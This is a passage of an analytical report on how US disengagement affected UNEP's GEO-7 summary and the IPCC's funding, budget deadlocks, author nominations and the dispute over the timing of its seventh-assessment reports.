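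Within days, delegations disagreed over whether to mention GEO-7 in one of the assembly's decisions. Some refused, arguing that governments had not approved its summary, and negotiators eventually deleted the reference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The lack of approval gave states that had blocked the summary in October, or had welcomed the blocking, a procedural reason to leave out the whole report.

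The ministerial declaration did welcome GEO-7. The United States dissociated itself from the declaration and from every resolution and decision, and the assembly adopted them anyway. Switzerland, on behalf of 58 states, regretted the challenges to the report and its summary and called for science free from political and financial interference. Australia and six other countries, including Japan and Canada, wanted UNEP's work to rely on GEO-7. A large group of governments was willing to support the report, but they had no agreed text to endorse.

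The assembly also ended a similar deadlock over UNEP's strategy for 2026–2029. Delegates removed the most contested references and approved the rest, with a statement that the document contained terms that governments had not agreed on and that these should not prejudge later negotiations. Twelve governments had written something similar in the annex in Johannesburg. Such a disclaimer might have allowed governments to approve the GEO-7 summary, but only if Saudi Arabia and the other objectors had accepted it.

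How much the missing summary matters depends on how people use the report. Delegates told the Bulletin's writers that they were worried about its uptake, and there are few signs of uptake from its first year. UNEP's annual report for 2025 features GEO-7, according to the United Nations' *Our planet. Our purpose*, and Capacity4dev's *Global Environmental Outlook 7, 2025* (2025) makes it available in a European Commission library. These entries show that sympathetic institutions are circulating the report, but not that a law, a negotiating text or a budget draws on it. One year is a short time for a report of this size, though, and nobody has demonstrated that the approved agriculture summary had a quick effect on budgets either.

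The loss of an approved summary therefore matters mainly to negotiators, who have no agreed sentences to quote. Everyone else can use the full report as it stands. The International AI Safety Report has no approval step, so it cannot lose a summary in this way, but it also cannot offer negotiators an agreed text.

### Objecting from inside and from outside

In 2008 the United States objected as a full participant. Its government employees were heavily involved in reviewing the drafts, and at Johannesburg its delegation fought to weaken the conclusions. Scoones's informants describe some of the final text as a fudge, and American pressure must be part of the reason. But the other governments got a finished summary, with a note from Washington calling the reports "a useful contribution", and readers can see which passages the United States disputed.

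In 2025 the United States skipped the negotiations and joined only for the decision. This was probably the worst combination for the other delegations, which had no Americans to negotiate wording with during the week and still faced an objection at the end that no change of wording could have met. Jake Schmidt's argument that an absent state does less harm than a hostile delegation assumes that the state stays away until the meeting is over. A government that has left the negotiations can still block a text if it remains a member and can join by phone.

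The decision rules widened the gap between the two outcomes. In Johannesburg, three governments withheld full approval of the summary, but the others could still approve it. Nairobi required consensus, so a handful of objections blocked the summary entirely. The IPCC's Principle 10, on recording differing views, would let climate delegates record objections much as the Johannesburg annex did, if enough of them are willing to use it. A footnote works best for a disagreement about a sentence or two, and a government that rejects most of a report has little to gain from one. The other governments still benefit, because they keep a summary they can quote to each other.

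## The climate panel's money, 2017 to 2026

The IPCC's seventh assessment has run into trouble over money long before reaching the stage at which governments blocked the GEO-7 summary. The United States stopped paying the panel in 2017 and again in 2025. Other donors more than made up the difference the first time, and the panel finished its sixth assessment, but in 2025 they gave no more than they had in 2024. By December 2026 governments were four weeks away from leaving the panel without a budget.

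### Who paid for the panel

Most of the trust fund pays for people from poorer countries to travel to meetings. The secretariat budgets 4,000 Swiss francs (CHF) for each journey and CHF 70,000 for each day of a plenary, so a four-day plenary with 120 funded journeys costs CHF 760,000. One round of author meetings for the three main volumes costs about CHF 1.5 million, roughly what the United States gave in the last year it contributed. These costs come from the budget paper that the secretary of the IPCC (2025) prepared for the Lima plenary. The paper also lists contributions since 1989.

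According to that list, the United States had given CHF 53.4 million by June 2025, out of CHF 177.2 million from all donors, which matches Carbon Brief's figure of about 30 percent. The European Union, the UNFCCC and Germany came next, with a little over CHF 12 million each. From 2014 to 2016, just before the first cut, the United States supplied between 44 and 45 percent of the money every year, so the long-run average understates how much the panel relied on it at that time.

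The accounts list separately Japan's funding for the technical support unit of the IPCC's task force on greenhouse gas inventories, which works on the methods countries use to count their emissions. Japan gave CHF 28 million for the unit up to 2013 and about CHF 13 million more by 2024. With its ordinary contributions, Japan's total is roughly CHF 47 million, not far behind the American total. But money for the unit can't pay for a Kenyan author to travel to a drafting meeting, for example, so it could not replace the American contributions when they stopped.

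Few other countries pay much. Fewer than 30 of the 195 members gave anything in 2024. Saudi Arabia has given a total of CHF 16,500 since 1989, all of it before 2010, and India does not appear on the list of contributors. Because the panel decides by consensus, either country could still hold up the budget.

Much of the panel's support never passes through the fund. In the first half of 2025, China and France hosted the technical support unit for the volume on climate science, and the Netherlands and Singapore hosted the one for impacts and adaptation. The IPCC still listed the United States and Malaysia as hosts of the unit for the volume on cutting emissions, although NASA ended the unit's American contract that year. Four countries, including the United States, hosted the centre that distributes the panel's data. WMO paid the secretary and UNEP the deputy secretary, while China lent the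 secretariat a junior officer. The accounts give no monetary value for most of this support, so nobody can work out from them what share of the panel's full cost the United States used to cover.

Sponsors can also start charging for support they used to provide in kind. From 2026 WMO, which sponsors the panel, is charging the fund CHF 300,000 a year for administrative services that used to be free. The charge was introduced while the panel's income was falling.

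Some published sources put the American payment in 2024 at about $1.45 million and others at $1.8 million. The budget paper records CHF 1,445,000, and the IPCC's financial procedures require it to keep its accounts in francs, so the lower figure is the franc amount mislabelled as dollars. The higher figure may be the same payment converted at a later exchange rate, since it comes to $1.8 million at $1.25 to the franc.

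### The first loss, 2017 to 2021

The United States gave the panel CHF 1.96 million in 2016 and nothing in 2017. In 2018, with Trump still in office, it gave CHF 388,399, about a fifth of the 2016 amount. By 2021 it was giving CHF 1.3 million, but its contributions never returned to the 2016 level.

The table gives the contributions that the IPCC recorded, in millions of francs. The last column includes donors without a column of their own.

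| Year | United States | France | European Union | Norway | Denmark | Netherlands | All donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.96 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.06 | – | – | 4.38 |
| 2017 | – | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 | – | 0.16 | 4.62 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 5.51 | 0.62 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 13.77 |
| 2019 | 0.38 | – | 1.19 | 1.03 | – | 0.11 | 5.40 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | – | – | 0.75 | – | 0.11 | 4.14 |
| 2021 | 1.31 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – | 0.10 | 6.65 |
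| 2022 | 1.40 | – | 1.82 | 0.69 | – | 0.10 | 7.99 |
| 2023 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 3.15 | 0.62 | – | – | 8.81 |
| 2024 | 1.45 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.53 | – | – | 5.29 |

Other donors reacted at once, raising their combined total from CHF 2.4 million in 2016 to CHF 4.6 million in 2017, more than enough to replace the American money. Britain's recorded contribution rose from CHF 139,000 to CHF 597,000, about half of it promised for the next two years. Sweden's rose from CHF 80,000 to CHF 393,000 and Switzerland's from CHF 100,000 to CHF 365,000. The Netherlands, which had given nothing in 2016, gave CHF 163,000 and then about CHF 100,000 a year until 2022. Ireland contributed for the first time, giving CHF 117,000.

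France helped the most. The table lists CHF 5.5 million from France for 2018, but CHF 4.7 million of that was a pledge, which France paid in four equal instalments from 2019 to 2022. The accounts usually record a pledge in the year the donor makes it. Denmark pledged CHF 1.5 million in 2018 and also finished paying in 2022. The panel therefore received less cash in 2018 than the table shows, and more in later years.

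The panel presumably had to draw on its reserves while it waited for some of this money. If so, it rebuilt them later, because the fund held CHF 17.8 million at the start of 2025.

Over the years 2017 to 2022 as a whole, other donors more than made up for the fall in American contributions. They gave an average of CHF 6.4 million a year, up from CHF 3.1 million a year from 2010 to 2016, which added about CHF 19.5 million over the six years. The American shortfall, measured against the earlier average, was about CHF 7.5 million.

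The panel nearly lost another contributor in May 2017, when the head of the UNFCCC secretariat proposed a budget that dropped the convention's payment to the IPCC. In *Concerns over proposed elimination of UNFCCC contribution to IPCC*, Chiang reported from the talks in Bonn that developing countries objected. The payments continued, at about CHF 280,000 a year in 2018 and 2019.

The panel also held its meetings online during the pandemic, which must have cut its travel costs sharply just as the sixth assessment was nearing completion. The first loss of American funding is therefore good evidence that other governments can replace that money, but somewhat weaker evidence that they can pay for a full assessment with in-person meetings.

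### The second loss

In 2025 the American payment stopped again. A fundraising paper that the secretary of the IPCC (2026) prepared for the Bangkok plenary gives preliminary figures for the year. The fund took in CHF 3.8 million and spent CHF 6.9 million, so its balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million.

If the United States had repeated its 2024 payment of CHF 1.445 million, the gap would still have been about CHF 1.7 million. The missing payment therefore accounts for 47 percent of the actual gap. Spending had already exceeded contributions in 2024, when the United States was still paying.

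The share of the decline due to donors other than the United States depends on the starting year. They gave about CHF 3.8 million in both 2024 and 2025, so virtually all of the fall between those years was due to the United States. But in 2023 they had given CHF 7.5 million. Most of the drop from 2023 to 2024 came from the European Union, whose recorded contribution fell from CHF 3.1 million to CHF 40,000.

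A three-year average is a fairer starting point, because the European Union's entries vary widely from year to year. From 2021 to 2023 the fund took in an average of CHF 7.8 million a year, including CHF 1.4 million from the United States. In 2025 it took in CHF 4 million less than that average. The United States accounted for about a third of the fall, and other donors for the rest. If the other donors had kept to their average of CHF 6.5 million, the panel's 2025 deficit would have been only about CHF 0.4 million, even without American money.

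Some of the European drop may still be due to timing. But other donors increased their contributions by CHF 2.2 million within a year of the American cut in 2017, while in 2025 the increase was close to zero. No one made a pledge in 2025 on the scale of the French one. The fundraising paper gives no explanation beyond "current geopolitical challenges".

The secretariat asked members for more money in July 2025. It also cut staff travel, planned meetings back to back, left a junior post vacant and looked for outside money for its pavilions at the climate summits. These savings are sensible but small compared with the panel's deficit of CHF 3 million a year.

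### Running the fund forward to 2029

The secretariat then projected the fund to the end of the assessment cycle in 2029. In its simplest case, donors keep giving CHF 3.8 million a year and the panel carries out its plans, which would cost CHF 8.8 million in 2026, CHF 9.8 million in 2027, CHF 7.6 million in 2028 and CHF 6.7 million in 2029.

The fund starts 2026 with CHF 14.7 million. It receives 3.8 million and spends 8.8 million, which leaves 9.7 million. In 2027, the most expensive year, it receives another 3.8 million and spends 9.8 million, which reduces the balance to 3.7 million. Income in 2028 raises that to 7.5 million, slightly less than the 7.6 million the panel plans to spend. The fund is therefore empty by the end of 2028, with one year of planned work left. To carry out that work, the panel would have to find CHF 2.9 million on top of the contributions it receives in 2029.

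The panel would be in difficulty well before then. The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million in reserve to pay for an orderly closure if one is needed, and the balance falls below that level in the second half of 2027.

Even these figures assume that the panel will underspend. The budgets the secretary proposed in Lima were higher, at CHF 12.1 million for 2026 and CHF 12.5 million for 2027, and the projection deducts the panel's usual savings. In 2025, for example, the panel spent two-thirds of its CHF 10.4 million budget. If it spent the proposed budgets in full, the money would run out during 2027.

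If the United States still paid its CHF 1.445 million a year, the panel's balance would be CHF 11.1 million at the end of 2026, 6.6 million in 2027, 4.2 million in 2028 and 2.8 million in 2029. The panel could finish its reports but would use part of its closure reserve. To finish them and keep the reserve intact, it needs CHF 5.8 million a year, which is CHF 2 million more than it received in 2025. The former American payment would cover nearly three-quarters of that increase.

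The other way to stay solvent is to spend less. The secretariat worked out two sets of cuts, most of which would start in 2027 in either set. The table compares them with the existing plans, again in millions of francs and with annual income of CHF 3.8 million.

| Year | Planned spending | Balance | Significant cuts: spending | Balance | Severe cuts: spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
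| 2026 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| 2027 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| 2028 | 7.6 | −0.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| 2029 | 6.7 | −3.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

Under the severe cuts, the fund's balance falls by CHF 4.5 million in 2026, because it is too late to save much that year. From 2027 the fund spends less than it receives, and the balance rises back to CHF 12.5 million.

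To get there, the panel would hold every meeting online, as it did during the pandemic. It would not edit, translate or print any of the seventh assessment's reports. It would also stop paying for outreach travel and media training, for the extra support that working group co-chairs can request, and for the software and database that countries use to calculate their emissions.

The Lima budgets put the secretariat's own costs at about CHF 3.2 million a year, slightly more than total spending under the severe cuts. The fund would therefore pay for the secretariat and very little else. Governments and institutes would have to pay for any assessment work that people couldn't do unpaid and by video call. The panel would remain solvent and so pass the first of the four tests, but only by doing worse on the other three.

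Under the milder set of cuts, the panel would still hold its plenaries, one bureau session a year and the last authors' meeting for each volume in person. It would pay to translate only the summaries for policymakers and the glossaries. The fund would then need CHF 4.1 million a year to finish the cycle with its CHF 5 million reserve intact, only 8 percent more than donors gave in 2025. This looks like the most realistic way to complete the reports, although the panel would begin its next cycle with only that reserve.

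Online meetings save money mainly on travellers from developing countries, so these countries bear most of the burden. Governments tried this on a small scale in December 2026, when they held a plenary session by video. More than 30 African countries wrote beforehand to warn about unreliable electricity and internet connections, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said that fewer than ten of them managed to take part. Decisions made at a plenary without most African countries will be hard to defend as those of the whole membership.

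### From June's warning to a partial budget

In the spring of 2026, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, thought the money should last until the reports were finished in 2029, with risks in some "worst-case" scenarios. "I don't have existential angst about it at the moment," he said in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. His secretariat's figures were more worrying. They show that the fund would run out even without a worst-case scenario, if donors repeated their 2025 contributions and the panel carried out its planned work.

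At the Bonn climate talks in June 2026, the IPCC announced that it had received only 19 percent of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. That was about CHF 2.3 million if governments had approved the CHF 12.1 million proposed in Lima. Donors were paying faster than in 2025, when the fund had received only CHF 1.2 million, or 11 percent of that year's budget, by the end of June. The amount was still far too small to cover planned spending of CHF 8.8 million, and the panel needed much more money in the second half of the year.

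In October a dispute over when the main reports were due became a bigger problem than the shortage of cash. The plenary in Addis Ababa was supposed to approve the 2027 budget. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin had pointed out in March that this budget would have to reflect the work ahead, which depended on the reports' due dates. Governments had been fighting over those dates since 2024. Saudi Arabia had warned in March that postponing the decision "risked a scenario in which the budget would not be approved", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*.

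After a week of talks in Addis Ababa, Skea suspended the session before delegates had settled the dates or the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that this left the panel with a "serious funding crisis". The secretariat then asked delegates to keep 1 to 3 December free for an online session (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

In the weeks in between, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the timetable, according to Berwyn (2026) in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*. Elorza (2026), in *COP-Gespräche 2/3*, interviewed Claudia Hitaj, Luxembourg's representative on the panel, under a headline about the threat to the IPCC's existence.

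The secretariat projected that the fund would end the year with nearly CHF 10 million, but the panel lacked permission to spend it. A large contribution from the United States or France in November would therefore not have helped. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author quoted by Carbon Brief, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not use the money it has, whether for its daily work or for in-person meetings.

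The American withdrawal made the panel poorer, and so made every line of its budget harder to defend. But the deadline that nearly stopped the panel's work at the end of 2026 came from governments that were still taking part. Carbon Brief reports that some of them objected to particular budget proposals because they thought these favoured one set of report dates. They could have raised the same objections even if the United States had paid in full.

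Governments agreed on the 2027 budget early on 4 December. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) describes the agreement as keeping the seventh assessment on track. The IPCC said in its press release that the agreement would let the panel "continue its work on all planned products" for the cycle. In the same release, Skea called the mood of the talks and members' commitment "encouraging signals of IPCC's resilience".

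Robert Vautard, the French climate scientist who co-chairs the working group on climate science, told the newspaper Le Figaro that the release was "optimistic", even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He acknowledged that the IPCC could continue its work, "but under very difficult conditions".

Vautard's view is more convincing. The agreement covered only part of the 2027 budget, which readers of the press release could easily miss. Skea himself called it a "severe compromise" to avoid a "precipice", and used the word "existential", which he had rejected in the spring. Gerrit Hansen, in a comment on the Carbon Brief article, and Carbon Brief's own reporter had both heard that the decision lets work continue up to the panel's 66th session but postpones other important milestones. The next session is due in Singapore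 in March 2027, so the agreement may have delayed the same argument by only a few months.

The compromise also brought in no money. It lets the secretariat draw on the balance, and the sums in the March projection still apply.

### Pledges, dues and permission to spend

The secretariat's modest main proposal is for countries that have never contributed to begin doing so and for existing donors to give more, including through multi-year pledges.

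Multi-year pledges to the IPCC have a decent record of being paid. Germany promised CHF 1.4 million in 2011 and paid it over four years. France and Denmark made pledges in 2018 that supported the sixth assessment through its most expensive phase, and the IPCC's accounts show that every instalment arrived. Together, those two pledges averaged about CHF 1.47 million a year, almost exactly the American payment of 2024. France and Denmark could therefore replace the United States, at least in cash, by making similar pledges again.

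Donors may give less, or nothing, once a pledge ends. France gave about CHF 600,000 in each of 2023 and 2024, roughly half of its former instalment, and Denmark has given nothing since it finished paying. If several donors start their pledges in the same year, the pledges may also end in the same year. Staggering them would help, as would timing them to run past the end of a cycle. A new government can also break a pledge.

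About 165 of the panel's members gave nothing in 2024. If each gave CHF 12,000 a year, the panel would have the extra CHF 2 million it needs to finish the cycle as planned. Trinidad and Tobago and South Africa already give about CHF 9,000 each. Even these amounts may be too much for the poorest members, but quite a few of the countries that give nothing are not poor.

The more ambitious idea is to replace voluntary contributions with fixed, assessed dues, along the lines of the clause that the panel has left in brackets since 2011. The UN climate convention already charges its parties this way. By 30 June 2026 it had received 67 percent of its €40.8 million core budget for the year, according to a secretariat note (UNFCCC 2026), while the IPCC had received 19 percent of its own budget at about the same time.

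The comparison makes fixed dues look slightly better than they are. The convention's fund for voluntary contributions had received 54 percent of its two-year budget after six months, so voluntary money doesn't always arrive late. Some parties also don't pay their dues. Another secretariat note, UNFCCC (2026), describes moving spending out of the core budget because of a "high level of outstanding contributions" and the income the secretariat expects to lose from "the withdrawal of a Party", which can only mean the United States.

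The IPCC could also lose money when the United States stops paying dues to the climate convention. The convention paid the panel CHF 231,593 in 2025, one of the larger contributions in the first half of that year. The convention's secretariat was ready to drop this payment in 2017 and may be tempted to do so again.

Fixed dues bind only members, so a state that leaves owes nothing for the years after its exit. UNESCO lost its American money despite having a fixed scale. If the IPCC adopted the draft clause, under which one country could provide up to 25 percent, the departure of the largest payer would leave a gap about as large as the one the United States left after 2024. Dues would help more with other donors, because they would make it harder for the European Union or Denmark to let a contribution lapse. Donors other than the United States account for two-thirds of the recent fall in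 income, which is a serious argument for fixed dues.

But governments would have to adopt the scale by consensus, and many of them now pay nothing and have no reason to agree to start. For 15 years the panel has failed to agree on even an "indicative" scale. Multi-year pledges need only the donor's consent, so they are much more likely to happen before the fund runs low in 2027.

Neither reform would have prevented the crisis of December 2026, when the panel had money but no authority to spend it. Preventing that would take a rule that lets the secretariat keep spending at the previous year's level whenever governments fail to agree on a new budget. The rule would cost nothing, but governments unhappy with the report dates would have to agree to it, and they would lose the leverage that a budget deadline gives them.

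## Who writes and who decides on the climate panel without the United States

Besides funding the IPCC, the United States supplied authors, most of the staff who organised one of the three main reports, and a delegation to the plenary. It stopped supplying them in early 2025. American scientists soon found another way onto the author teams, and other countries now pay for part of the lost staff office. Nobody can replace a missing government in the plenary, but members were already arguing there about the reports' dates a year before the Americans stayed away.

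### The office behind the report on cutting emissions

Days before the IPCC's plenary in Hangzhou in February 2025, the Trump administration ordered government scientists to stop work on the panel's reports, according to media accounts cited by The Japan Times. They included Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of Working Group III, which writes the report on cutting emissions. Calvin did not travel to Hangzhou, and NASA ended its contract for the group's technical support unit.

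The unit had three offices. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025), which the co-chairs submitted a month before the plenary, list five staff in Washington, an editing, graphics and web team in Asheville, North Carolina, and an office at a university in Kuala Lumpur. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* puts the American share of the staff at nine out of ten. The staff had just helped run a meeting of about 280 participants in Kuala Lumpur, where experts drafted the outlines of all three reports.

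The Malaysian office was not ready to take over, because it had an administrator and some temporary helpers but no full-time scientist. By luck, the co-chairs had advertised for a senior science officer in late January, and applications closed two weeks after the Hangzhou session. The IPCC's (2025) budget paper for Lima then added CHF 904,508 for the Malaysian office. This money, which helped make up for the loss of American staff, came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, and from sums that the United States had earmarked for the office in 2023 and 2024.

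Working Group III has kept going. Its authors attended the first joint meeting of all three groups in December 2025, and by June 2026 each group had advanced its first draft, according to PINA. Working Group III met online that spring because of travel restrictions in the Middle East, while the other two met in person. It helped that the staff cut came before the panel had chosen the authors. Losing nine of ten staff in the middle of a review, with thousands of comments to sort, would probably have done more damage.

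Kate Calvin lost her NASA job but is still co-chair. Governments elected the panel's officers in July 2023 for the whole cycle, so NASA could not remove her from the post. "Kate is there and we see no route to her leaving that role," Jim Skea said in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. At the Bangkok plenary in March 2026, Calvin responded to governments' questions about the group's progress, including a series of Saudi objections. Another American, Ko Barrett, was the panel's interim secretary when it prepared for its Addis Ababa meeting that autumn.

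### Nominations without the State Department

A scientist who wants to write for the IPCC normally applies to a national "focal point", often a ministry, which sends a selection of names to the panel. The State Department cancelled the American nomination process in 2025.

Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* describes the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which universities formed soon after the government decided to skip the Hangzhou meeting. The American Geophysical Union, a large association of Earth and space scientists, hosts the alliance, and the founding members include Princeton, Yale, the University of California San Diego and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. The alliance invited researchers to nominate themselves as authors or reviewers.

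Ten American universities could nominate authors because they were official observers at the IPCC, so the names reached the panel without going through the US government. The web portal for nominations went up in late February and early March, when nobody knew whether the government would open its own process before the panel's deadline. Pamela McElwee, a Rutgers University professor who helped to coordinate the effort, told Inside Climate News that it presented a "nice united front".

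The Americans also needed someone other than their government to pay for their travel. Skea said that philanthropic support had let the five Americans writing a special report on cities attend meetings in person. That is a small group, and the main reports will need several more years of travel. The American Academy's experience with IIASA is a reason for caution, because private donors covered only just over half of the first year's dues. The writing is mostly unpaid, and Richard Alley, a former IPCC author at Pennsylvania State University, said that it can take hundreds of hours.

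McElwee worried less about the number of American authors than about whether the government would tell them what they may do. University scientists are freer from such control than NASA staff, but many depend on federal research grants, so the government could pressure them without giving an order.

### How many Americans are left

The panel's records list 210 American authors for the fifth assessment, completed in 2014, and 46 for the seventh, Inside Climate News reported. These are the most often quoted figures, but they make the US exit look far more damaging than it was because they leave out the sixth assessment.

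Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counts authors by the country where they work and finds 74 in the United States for the sixth assessment and 55 for the seventh. The panel's figure of 46 is lower, probably because it counts citizens. Many authors work abroad. Of the 59 based in Britain, for example, 28 are citizens of other countries.

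| Assessment | How counted | US authors | All authors | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Panel's records | 210 | – | – |
| Sixth | Place of work | 74 | 721 | 10% |
| Seventh | Place of work | 55 | 664 | 8% |
| Seventh | Panel's records | 46 | 664 | 7% |

More than four-fifths of the fall since the fifth assessment had therefore happened by 2018, when Tandon's outlet, Carbon Brief, made its count for the sixth. The fraction is rough because the counting methods differ, but correcting for that could not plausibly place most of the decline in 2025. The first Trump administration was in office by 2018, so politics may have contributed to the earlier fall too, although the government was still nominating authors then.

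The number of authors working in the United States fell by 19 between the sixth and seventh assessments. McElwee said that it was as high as in the previous cycle, but these figures don't support this. The loss is still small for a country whose government had nominated nobody. Seven of the 19 were from a federal agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, listed as retired since April 2025. Universities could nominate authors in the government's place, but they couldn't free government scientists to take part.

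Scientists from other countries have filled the places. The panel says 51 percent of the 664 authors come from developing countries and economies in transition, the first time they have been a majority. Tandon's count by citizenship shows an even split between the global north and south, probably because it puts all of Europe in the north. By place of work, the south's share is 42 percent, still a record. McElwee welcomed the change and said fewer Americans had "made space for other folks". Skea also saw more strong candidates coming from China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya.

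The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records objections from Panama, India and Saudi Arabia that an even split is not balanced when there are so many developing countries. Russia complained that the selection had been unfair to its government. Even so, the author teams are less American and more representative than in any earlier assessment, which should make the reports more legitimate to most governments.

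### American data and models

Benjamin Horton told The Japan Times before the Hangzhou meeting that "without the U.S., the IPCC fails." Horton, who directs the Earth Observatory of Singapore and has contributed to past assessments, argued that the United States puts more money and people into climate science, collects more data and runs more models than all other countries together. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch climate researcher and another past contributor, thought the panel would survive a permanent American exit, although he called such an exit "highly problematic".

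Horton's claim is too strong as a description of the IPCC itself. Most of the panel's money has come from donors other than the United States, and only about 18 percent of its past authors have been American. Drafting has also continued for almost two years without American delegates, which suggests that the panel has not failed.

There is a better argument that the panel depends on the United States for data and models. American satellites and ground stations were essential to its earliest reports, and American researchers began the best-known record of carbon dioxide in the air in Hawaii in the 1950s. Bloomberg Law's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) says that the Trump administration has closed key science programmes and cut funding sharply.

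The panel assesses published research, so cuts to American science affect its reports only after a delay. If a satellite stops working in 2026, its data will be missing from papers published in the following years. Much of the literature for the seventh assessment already exists. Climate Analytics (2024), a climate research institute, reported an estimate that by the end of 2024 Working Group I, which covers climate science, would have as much new research to assess as it had in the entire sixth cycle.

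The eighth assessment is therefore more exposed than the seventh. Europe, Japan and China have their own satellites and climate models, and Skea has noted a growing share of research from Europe, China and India. Some losses would still be permanent, because measurements missed in one year cannot be taken later. Horton may turn out to be right about the quality of the science in the 2030s, but the cause would be cuts to American research, which could happen just as easily with a US delegation in the plenary.

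### A dispute over ten months

The plenary has had much more trouble than the author teams. In January 2024 governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029, but they could not agree on dates for the three main reports that come before it, and they have now failed to do so at six sessions in a row. According to Carbon Brief, governments settled the dates within two years in each of the six earlier cycles. The current cycle began nearly three and a half years ago.

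The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' collective progress under the Paris climate agreement. Each stocktake feeds into the next round of national climate targets. After the first, in 2023, the governments in the climate convention invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its reports with the second, which ends at a climate summit in November 2028.

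In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan lists:

| Proposal | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

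Everyone accepts spring 2028 for the first report. The working groups' co-chairs proposed option 1, and option 3 is based on submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. The last report would appear ten months later under option 3 than under option 1, and this delay matters because it would move the report from before the summit to after it.

Many developed countries and most of the states most exposed to climate change want all three reports in 2028. Vanuatu argued in Lima that a delay would deprive countries of scientific information before important meetings, and the Netherlands said in Bangkok that late reports would be much less relevant to policy. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three by April 2028, in time for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends that June. Bill Hare, the head of Climate Analytics, recalled that IPCC authors had attended the workshops of the first stocktake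 and challenged weak arguments from countries.

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal opponents of speeding up the reports to meet the stocktake. They argue that scientists and officials in poorer countries need longer to prepare, review and approve the reports. Kenya wants no back-to-back reviews and no clashes with the UN climate talks. Its representative, Patricia Nying'uro, has said that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish work that the reports can cite. Saudi Arabia called it "improper" to compress the cycle to suit an outside timetable. Russia told the Bangkok session that the stocktake was not the key to the panel's success, and India says the panel's work goes beyond monitoring one agreement.

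India also pointed out in Bangkok that the stocktake comes every five years but an assessment takes about seven, so even if the panel finished its reports very early this time, it would have nothing ready for the third stocktake in 2033. The panel looked at this mismatch as early as 2017. It considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping seven and adding special reports for each stocktake. The group it set up to choose among these options deadlocked.

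The supporters of 2028 deny that their schedule is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis noted that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last, and Luxembourg said it should be compared with the fifth cycle because the pandemic had delayed the sixth. Option 1 would take five years and two months from the opening session to the last of the three reports, which is shorter than the fifth cycle's six years but slightly longer than the fourth cycle.

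Governments have approved three reports within four months before. They did it in about three months in 2007, although they had fewer studies to deal with then.

Some people suspect that the talk of capacity is a pretext. After Bangkok, France complained of "attempts to arbitrarily slow down and postpone" the reports. According to Changemakr Asia, three delegates alleged that China and some richer developing countries feared the findings would put them under pressure to cut emissions. Kenya rejects such suspicions, according to *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics* (Matiashe, 2026).

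Kari de Pryck, who lectures in environmental sciences at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusivity are legitimate. This seems right, and the difference shows in which countries are commenting. Saudi Arabia doesn't lack experts, since one of its petroleum research centres has five authors in the current assessment, as many as Britain's Met Office. Tanzania, Burundi and Guinea, which sided with Saudi Arabia on procedure in Bangkok, have a much stronger case that they lack experts. Poor countries are divided, however, and Nepal, Bangladesh and Haiti leaned towards the opposing side.

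### What the American absence changed

The dispute over when to finish the reports began before the United States withdrew. In 2024, US delegates and a majority of other countries supported the proposal to finish all the reports before the stocktake, according to Changemakr Asia's *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*. The opponents were still able to block it because any objection can stop a decision, however many governments are in favour.

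At the first session without the United States, in Hangzhou, governments agreed on the outlines of all three main reports, which allowed the panel to begin looking for authors.

The absence of the United States may have made a settlement harder. Sue Biniaz recalled that American diplomats used to broker deals at the UN climate talks, and a compromise such as option 2 needs somebody to persuade both sides. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the countries opposing the faster schedule were gaining influence because of a "leadership vacuum". This is a campaigner's impression and is difficult to test, because the same countries could already block a decision when the United States was there.

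The effect of the exit also depends on what kind of delegation President Trump would otherwise have sent. In Nairobi in October 2025, his officials skipped the negotiations over the GEO-7 summary and then objected to most of the report. A delegation with similar instructions would have been unlikely to broker agreements in Lima or Bangkok, and could have blocked decisions that the panel took. The panel would probably have lost the United States as a mediator after January 2025 even if the country had stayed.

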